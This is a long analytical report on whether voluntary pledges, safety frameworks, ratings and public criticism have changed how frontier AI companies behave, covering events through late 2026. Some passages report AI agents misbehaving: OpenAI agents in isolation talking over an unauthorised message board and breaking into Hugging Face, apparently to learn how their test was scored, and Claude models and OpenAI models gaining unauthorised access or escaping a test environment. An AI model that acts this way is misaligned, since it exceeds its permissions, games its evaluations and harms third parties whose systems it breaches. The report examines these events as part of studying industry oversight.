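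The White House text contains eight commitments, several of them vague. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it had a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

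The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9 percent in one place, which cannot be right. No company got full marks, and even if the other five had each met two of the three indicators, the average would have been only 21 percent.)

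These scores measure what companies had published by the end of December 2024, which may differ from what they had done. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they guard their weights, since the details could help a thief. A company that scored zero may therefore have acted without publishing it. Other scores are too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a documented step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no images or audio could pass the indicators on labelling AI-generated pictures and sound without doing anything.

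Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell. All 16 described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two that had tested for every danger on the White House's list. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which nearly every company keeps the easy promises but few keep the demanding ones.

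The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than a year to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already suited the promises. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for other companies. The forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments, which may have helped. But its members also build the most capable models and may have had testing programmes before anyone asked for promises.

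The wording made some promises almost impossible to break. The first seven companies signed a version that covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time, and the later version covered only models more powerful than the signer's own best model. Companies also committed to "advancing privacy" without saying by how much.

A promise with a specific number is easier to judge. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the team doing this research, and Fortune magazine reported that the team had never received close to that share. This promise was separate from those OpenAI made to the White House, so it did not affect the company's score.

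### Safety frameworks with a deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined them later. The signers included several companies that had made no promise to the White House, such as xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) in China. Each company was to explain in its framework which risks it considered intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do as a model came close to posing them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own limits.

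Three of the signers already had a framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit. Magic, a small American developer, published a policy later in 2024, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists alongside the frameworks of much larger companies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks in February 2025. xAI produced only a draft by the deadline. It promised to publish a revised version within three months but took six. By late March 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

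Several companies published safety frameworks in the few weeks before the Paris summit, although no law required them to do so by then. This is some of the best evidence that a promise without a penalty changed what companies did. Some of them might have published a framework eventually, but it is unlikely that they would all have chosen the same few weeks by chance. Most likely, they did not want to arrive in Paris without one.

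Writing a framework takes little effort, though, and eight of the 20 signers were missing from METR's count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no full framework more than a year later, and advised both to publish one. Falling short of a well-known framework may have caused a company some embarrassment, but critics had less to quote against one that had never published a framework.

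Some developers also acted on their frameworks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added the stricter safeguards that its policy required for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It could no longer rule out that the model was that dangerous, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Such safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions, but neither company had to keep its model off the market.

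### Rewriting the promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework committed it to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. The second version, from October 2024, let the chief executive and another senior official approve quicker or simpler substitute measures that gave the same level of assurance. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks without saying so, classes this change as replacing a promise to pause with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk. Anthropic kept a narrower pledge to stop training a sufficiently capable model until its security was good enough.

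On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and what the company would do depends partly on whether it is in the lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made parts of their safety frameworks depend on what competitors did.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Later position |
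|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release whenever it cannot meet its own safety procedures | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone; any delay depends partly on its position among competitors |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stays "critical" despite safeguards | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
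| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put a model on hold, or take other protective steps, if safeguards are not ready in time | February 2025: adopting some safeguards may depend on whether other developers do |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model with a critical risk that it cannot reduce | Weakened by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |

OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause. Before relaxing a requirement, it would confirm that the danger from rivals was real, announce the change publicly and determine that overall risk would not rise much. It would also remain more careful than the rival. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Meta has since renamed its document the Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) dates version 2.1 to October 2026.

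Some revisions made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added tests for whether a model manipulates people or pursues aims of its own, and extended its rules to models it uses only internally. But frequent revision makes any promise harder to track. Anthropic lists one new version of its policy in February 2026, two in April and one in May, and another took effect in July. Anthropic announced that the February version removed firm promises to act alone, but *Silent Revision* found that the announcement did not mention one of them, a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances.

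Whether Anthropic broke its word is disputed. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy, and it published the new version with an explanation. There is also no public evidence that it was about to train a model the old rule would have stopped. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because others can rely on it when pausing would hurt the company, and they cannot rely on it much if the company can withdraw it shortly before then.

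The revision also lowers the standard Anthropic will be held to in the future. In Guzman's theory, a company loses reputation when it does less than people expected of it. Anthropic's critics were angry in 2026 because they had expected it to pause. If it trains a dangerous model next year while a competitor is close behind, its policy will allow this, and critics may have less reason to be angry.

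### The argument against pausing alone

The main reason Anthropic gave for narrowing its safety pledge was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would fall behind (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic had hoped that the industry would come to agree about the risks, but said it had not. It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

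The argument depends on how far ahead the careful company is. Suppose it leads a careless rival by two months and needs three months to make its model safe. If it pauses, the rival overtakes it, and the public faces the rival's model anyway. A company with a six-month lead could pause for three months and still be first. This may be why Anthropic treats being in the lead as a separate case.

A company can also misjudge its own lead, or consider itself the careful one when others would disagree. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta can each make Anthropic's argument about a rival. If they all do, none pauses, and the industry moves as fast as its least careful company, even though most of the companies say they would prefer to go slower.

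The argument also leaves out what rivals would learn from a pause. A company that stops selling its best product gives stronger evidence of danger than one that issues a warning and keeps selling. Governments might act on that evidence, and researchers at rival companies might demand that their employers pause too. No leading developer has paused for long, so no one knows whether the others would follow or take its customers.

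Competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, so it was foreseeable that the promise would be hard to keep. By 2026, however, Anthropic had seen two of its main rivals make their own frameworks depend on what others did. This looks like a cascade in reverse, in which each company that loosens its commitments makes others more likely to do the same. The dates and Anthropic's explanation are consistent with this, but all three companies also faced the same growing competition and might have changed course independently.

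In Granovetter's terms, a developer that promises to pause only if others do has a threshold above zero. If every developer makes only that promise, none will pause first. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed some agreement, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). None of them announced a pause of his own. They might still pause together, because an agreement that took effect for everyone on the same day would not require anyone to go first.

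Each would then have to believe that the others had stopped. Amodei made a separate promise that could help: Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Anthropic began to keep its promise within about a month, giving six METR staff such access in October. Granting access is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, but an evaluator with this access could eventually tell competitors whether training had stopped.

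OpenAI halted the rollout of one model on 28 September 2026 because of safety concerns, the day before its president went to the White House to sign a new set of promises. Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up sales for safety. It is weaker evidence that reputation restrains developers. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so a second incident could have brought more lawsuits as well as more disgrace. The staff may also simply have thought the model was unsafe.

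### The return of military work

Companies have also abandoned limits on military use. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. Google promised in 2018, after protests by its staff, not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew that promise in February 2025.

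These reversals differ from the pause because many people do not think military work is reckless. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. A researcher who agrees would see the original ban as a mistake and would not think less of Google for removing it. The bans were also the companies' own policies, which they changed mostly in public.

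Still, the episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes that companies will keep a commitment because their competitors have all made it too. Once OpenAI had changed its policy, a company that did the same looked less unusual, much as Finland's departure from the landmine treaty looked less shocking after the Baltic states and Poland had recommended leaving. Companies also might not have wanted to refuse the Pentagon, which in July 2025 awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That is modest for companies of their size, so good relations with the government probably mattered too.

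Anthropic kept two narrower limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, even when the Pentagon objected. The institute's reviewers still criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. A narrow limit may be easier to defend than a general ban because the company can still serve the customer in other ways, but it also leaves more room for work that critics find objectionable.

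### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute says one aim of its index is to make safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June. Seven outside reviewers then graded them in six areas covering 37 indicators.

The Future of Life Institute gives these grades, where "existential safety" means roughly how well a company is prepared to keep control of AI systems that could threaten humanity:

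| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute also writes that no company scores above a C− on existential safety, which is true but misleading because the highest grade in the table is a D+.

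The institute campaigns for binding rules on AI, and a finding that companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves supports its case. The grades may still be right, but reviewers less worried than this panel about losing control of AI might have graded that area more generously or given it less weight. The reviewers also decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence.

Openness affects the grades as well. Axios reports that five companies answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The five that answered also ranked in the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may have raised a company's grade, particularly since information sharing is one of the six areas graded.

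The grades do not directly measure whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek signed neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones, so it had fewer promises to break, but it received a failing grade because the reviewers thought its practices were poor. Anthropic promised more than any other company and ranked first even after it had withdrawn its commitment to pause. A company may therefore get a better grade by making many promises and keeping only some of them than by keeping every one of a few.

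There is little sign that the index has raised standards. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the December 2025 edition, only Meta's overall grade rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more than half now took part, though hardly any had shown interest at first. Taking part suggests that companies care how the index grades them, but it does not yet show that they would delay a model to improve their grade.

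### When outsiders find a danger

If an outside researcher finds that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, the company can block such answers, restrict who may use the model, or do nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how often companies respond to such findings. They collected 449 reports on AI models, published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

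Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to 25 of them, but not to the other 154 (86 percent). To count, a response had to be a particular fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding.

This is a demanding standard, and a company could miss it without having ignored the danger. It might have fixed the fault quietly to avoid alerting criminals, or replaced the model with a safer one without naming the researcher who complained. Its own testers might have found the problem first, or it might have disagreed that the finding was serious. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is little public evidence that companies respond consistently. Wang's scores have the same weakness, because both studies count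 a company's silence as a failure.

The small number of reported fixes still matters, because a company has an obvious reason to publicise a fix that makes it look responsible. It suggests either that many findings led to no fix or that companies expected little credit for one. Companies may also have feared that admitting a fault would help someone sue them. Whatever the reason, customers and researchers cannot reward a careful company for fixes they never hear about.

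The study documented some government use of the findings in policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case involved binding action. It proposes borrowing from fields such as medicine and transport, where formal procedures require a company to respond to a reported danger and let someone check the repair. Publishing more findings may do little if nobody is required to respond to them.

### Did approaching laws do the work?

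The White House announced the companies' 2023 promises together with plans for an executive order and legislation, according to the copy of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. The companies said they would keep the promises until rules on the same subjects came into force. So they could reasonably expect a law when they signed, and some may have hoped that good behaviour would delay or soften it.

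However, the expectation of future laws cannot easily explain everything the companies did. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, two years before California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Nobody could have known in 2023 what such an act would require. The Seoul deadline had no legal force, so a developer that wanted only to obey future rules could have waited to see them.

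Later frameworks cannot be credited to reputation alone, because developers now also face legal requirements backed by fines. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as these deadlines approached.

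The promises also influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators who wanted rules for dangerous models could point to the companies' own documents, which made it harder for the industry to call such rules impossible. This may be the promises' most lasting effect, since a developer in California must now have a framework that was once voluntary.

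But a law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. In 2023, a firm promise to pause put only Anthropic's reputation at risk. After January 2026 it could also have created legal risk, and Anthropic removed it less than two months later. Anthropic cited competition and the lack of effective regulation, and there is no public evidence that liability influenced the decision. Even so, the incentive to promise less will affect every developer deciding how precisely to word its next framework.

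The laws also leave many decisions to companies. SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop training a model. Rost describes voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design of the six AI governance arrangements he compares, but includes them because they govern the most capable models in practice. Voluntary commitments also still largely govern the hardest decision, which is when to stop training.

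### "Morally binding"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and create a board committee to read the results. The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from hacking into systems. This was a pressing concern because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found four cases, among some 141,000 records of its own tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

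Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The same article reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before. The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

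The companies had a large part in deciding what to promise. *Exclusive: How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. An accord that a competitor's chief executive drafted in a few days, and that five other companies accepted at once, is unlikely to require much of any of them, though a stricter one might have had fewer signatures.

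The threat of a federal law gives companies less reason to keep this accord than it gave them to keep their 2023 promises. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps", but Trump opposes such legislation and Congress is deadlocked. The government has other ways to reward or punish the companies, since it buys their products and controls exports of Nvidia's chips. A company that embarrassed the president by ignoring an agreement he had signed might worry more about how the government would respond than about its moral obligations.

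The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and announced when it will introduce technical controls |
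| 31 January 2027 | Adopted at least basic standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Deadlines make it much easier to catch a company that does nothing. Journalists can ask all six companies on 1 January whether they have hired an auditor, and one that has not will stand out from the others. The Seoul deadline produced a burst of activity in this way. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House also published a fairly specific purpose for the controls, which is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

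A company can hire an auditor without acting on the audit, and outside auditors made no clear difference to the chemical companies in Responsible Care. The companies in the accord choose their own minimum standards, and the published deadlines do not require them to make an auditor's findings public or to hold back a model that fails. There is also no date by which the auditors must finish, so all six companies could meet every deadline before an auditor has reported on any model.

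## Has public condemnation changed what AI companies do?

In May 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that moral disgust could slow AI more than a law or a formal moratorium. AI companies depend on skilled staff, investors and suppliers, who care what others think of them. If most people came to see the pursuit of human-level AI as evil, Miller expected researchers to move to other jobs and investors to avoid AI companies, as some already avoid tobacco. Suppliers of chips, offices and legal advice would also avoid these companies for fear of being stigmatized themselves. Laws would then be easier to pass, because politicians would be banning something that voters already hated.

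Miller thought AI researchers were especially easy to shame, because they are used to admiration and can earn a good living in cybersecurity or computer games instead. He expected much of the public disgust to come from lost jobs, pornography and violence rather than from fear of extinction. He later urged critics to condemn the people who build AI as well as the technology. He argued that nobody will believe critics who say a company endangers everyone's children but stay on friendly terms with its staff. He also said critics should welcome back anyone who leaves and speaks out.

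His precedents include research on intelligence and on the genetics of behaviour, where he believes activists deterred students and cut off government funding. But those researchers, like the biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA, needed university posts and public grants. An AI developer that sells its models can keep paying its staff even if much of the public dislikes the company.

### Would the right people leave?

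Some people who share Miller's alarm doubt that blame works when most of the public does not think the act is wrong. Many people still consider building advanced AI respectable or even admirable. But a norm against hiding a danger from the people exposed to it already exists, so blame might work better against an executive who plays down the risks than against an ordinary engineer. Supporters of stigma reply that somebody has to act on a norm before it is common. A merchant who refuses to deal with liars may look eccentric at first, but he may gradually build a circle of honest partners. In Granovetter's model, he has a threshold of zero, and his effect depends on whether anyone else is nearly ready to join him.

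Disgrace may also drive out cautious researchers faster than their colleagues. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 40 of them cautious, and loses half of the cautious ones but only a tenth of the others. It would have 74 researchers left, 20 of them cautious, so the cautious share would fall from 40 to 27 percent. The company would probably work more slowly, but fewer people inside would object to a dangerous shortcut. Miller's own account of stigmatised sciences supports this objection, since he observed that the people who stay in them tend to be stubborn and thick-skinned. He replies that careful people have worked inside AI companies for years and the race has only sped up, so losing them would remove less protection than it seems.

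Condemnation may also lead people who stay at AI companies to stop listening to critics. When a discussion of Miller's proposal turned to comparisons with Nazis, an OpenAI alignment researcher wrote that such comparisons put him off talking to the critics and that radicals often delay the causes they support. Others suggested condemning the work and the company but not the individual, because someone already labelled evil has little reason to change his mind gradually. Miller answered that a decade of polite persuasion had failed. Even if it had, condemnation would not necessarily work better.

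### Statements that executives could sign

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *Statement on AI Risk*, one of the early public statements about the dangers of AI. The one-sentence statement blamed nobody and declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its introduction, it was meant to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts were worried. This is a sensible remedy for the silence Kuran describes, in which people hide a view because they think few others share it.

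Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement. So did Dario Amodei and three other leaders of Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). They gave up nothing by signing, because the statement did not ask any company to change what it was doing. Signing may have made them look more responsible. But it also gave later critics something to quote, and an executive who has publicly compared AI to nuclear war can't easily dismiss people who ask why he is building it.

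In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for something much harder for an AI company to accept, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but the heads of the leading developers did not. In a poll the institute published alongside the call, 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built, and only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. These figures are better evidence of unease than of willingness to boycott AI companies, because the institute was campaigning for the ban and people answering a survey lose nothing by choosing caution.

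No leading developer is known to have given up the goal of building superintelligence in response to public condemnation. The word "superintelligence" became more respectable. Within a year, Meta put it in the title of its safety framework, and President Trump adopted it as a name for AI in general.

In July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, employees of AI developers published an appeal asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, nearly half of them from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An appeal that a chief executive can sign is unlikely to disgrace him, and this one asked the government to act rather than his company. But 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that many employees still thought it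 was risky to admit their worries, even when some of their bosses shared them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. This made his warning more credible, because people often suspect that employees exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to raise their company's value.

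Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Their warnings were similar to Coxon's, and Leike was much more senior than he was. Coxon benefited because Americans had since turned against data centres, mostly over matters such as electricity bills. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence of whether he was right.

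Coxon's colleagues made his warning harder to dismiss. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human intentions, agreed with him and put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Machine learning researchers had already given such estimates in a 2022 survey, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent.

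Politicians reacted to the extinction warning within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. But the Pentagon rejected the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic also pointed to its safety policy, although seven months earlier it had removed its general promise to pause on its own.

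The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in the following days, but none of them paused unilaterally. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, credit these calls with drawing still more attention to the subject. Part of the difficulty was that Coxon had not accused Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps later. Anthropic could have satisfied him only by leaving the race, which would have meant giving up most of its business.

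On 8 October Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, which is close to what Miller had in mind. If hundreds of researchers had left, the companies would have lost staff they value highly, but there is no public count of how many did. If everyone who puts safety first took Bengio's advice, however, the public would have fewer witnesses inside the companies. Hubinger and Marks could confirm what Coxon wrote because they still worked at Anthropic.

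### Calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while itself warning that such AI could escape human control. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropping its promises to pause unilaterally and lobbying to weaken safety bills. About 90 people signed at first, and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers' own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

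The signers included Nobel laureates, AI safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible. This breadth made the statement newsworthy but limits what anyone can infer from it. Verdon and the safety researchers could agree that Anthropic was hypocritical without agreeing that it should slow down. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also focuses on the gap between Anthropic's image and its conduct.

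A company accused of being less careful than it claims can become more careful or stop calling itself careful. Anthropic's critics want it to become more careful, but dropping the claim is easier. Other developers may also conclude that promising little is safer, since Anthropic attracted this statement even though the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had graded it above all its rivals that summer. In defence of the signers, Anthropic uses its reputation to recruit staff and win customers, so exposing a false reputation would remove an unearned advantage. This could help other companies compete honestly on safety, provided that outsiders can tell which companies are safer.

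### When companies gave way

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and within about a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise. The company gave up a real means of keeping people quiet. Coxon still owned OpenAI shares when he criticised it in 2026, and he might have risked losing them under the old terms.

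Reputation probably explains most of this change. OpenAI's own staff were an unusually powerful audience for the criticism, because the clauses threatened their pay and they could quit. The clauses were also legally doubtful, so OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a lawsuit, but no regulator had ordered it to act within a week. The criticism also seems to have influenced a competitor. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, which summarises a critic's account, reports that Anthropic had similar clauses in some severance agreements and withdrew them only after the criticism of OpenAI.

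Criticism was less reliable at getting companies to publish safety reports on time. The Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies had led people to expect a report with each important model, but in 2025 three developers released models without one.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | A short one about three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None, because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model |
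| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | About six weeks later |

Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI before it published its report, which fits the idea that developers care about their peers' opinion. But the European Union's first duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, between the model's release and the report, so xAI also had a legal reason to write one. Google called its model experimental at first and may have planned to publish later anyway. None of the companies withdrew its model while it finished the documentation, so even where criticism worked, it only got the documentation published.

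In June 2026, users objected to a feature of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, that could pass requests for help with building advanced AI models to a weaker model without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed within days to make the switch visible, but the company continued to reroute these requests. The critics were customers who wanted to know what they were paying for, so commercial interest explains the change at least as well as shame does.

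The outside assessors are the most important change of this kind. In October 2026 Anthropic admitted six METR staff. It cannot veto what they report, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies gave up some secrecy and risked an embarrassing report, though no law required it.

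Amodei proposed such access within about a week of Coxon's resignation, so the surge of attention may well have hastened the proposal, but it did not start the discussion. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models, after an essay Hassabis published in July. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. A company that expects such a law, or wants one to bind its competitors, has a reason to offer access early.

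Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find. Testers could still make reputation a more effective restraint, because they raise the chance that someone notices a broken promise. It is unknown whether a company would hold back a profitable model because of their findings.

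In all these cases, critics asked for something specific that the company could do quickly without falling behind its competitors. OpenAI could release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in a few days and still train its next model on schedule. When people asked the same companies to stop building superintelligence, the companies responded only with speeches and proposals.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

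In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

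The break-in is a good test of what scandal can do. Governments often take months or years to say who was behind a cyberattack, but OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible for this one and called it a "warning shot". The victim was a well-known company, the failure was easy to understand, and both social and legal pressure followed.

| 2026 | Pressure | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
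| July–August | Staff appeal; METR's findings; demands from members of Congress | OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training during their investigations; OpenAI began training a stronger model on 28 August |
| September | Coxon's resignation | Amodei and Altman promised access for outside assessors; OpenAI halted the rollout of one model |
| October | Bengio's appeal; questions from the European Commission | Anthropic admitted METR staff |
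| November | California sued OpenAI on the 16th | OpenAI announced its four assessors |
| December | Reports that the Commission planned formal investigations | No known change in response so far |

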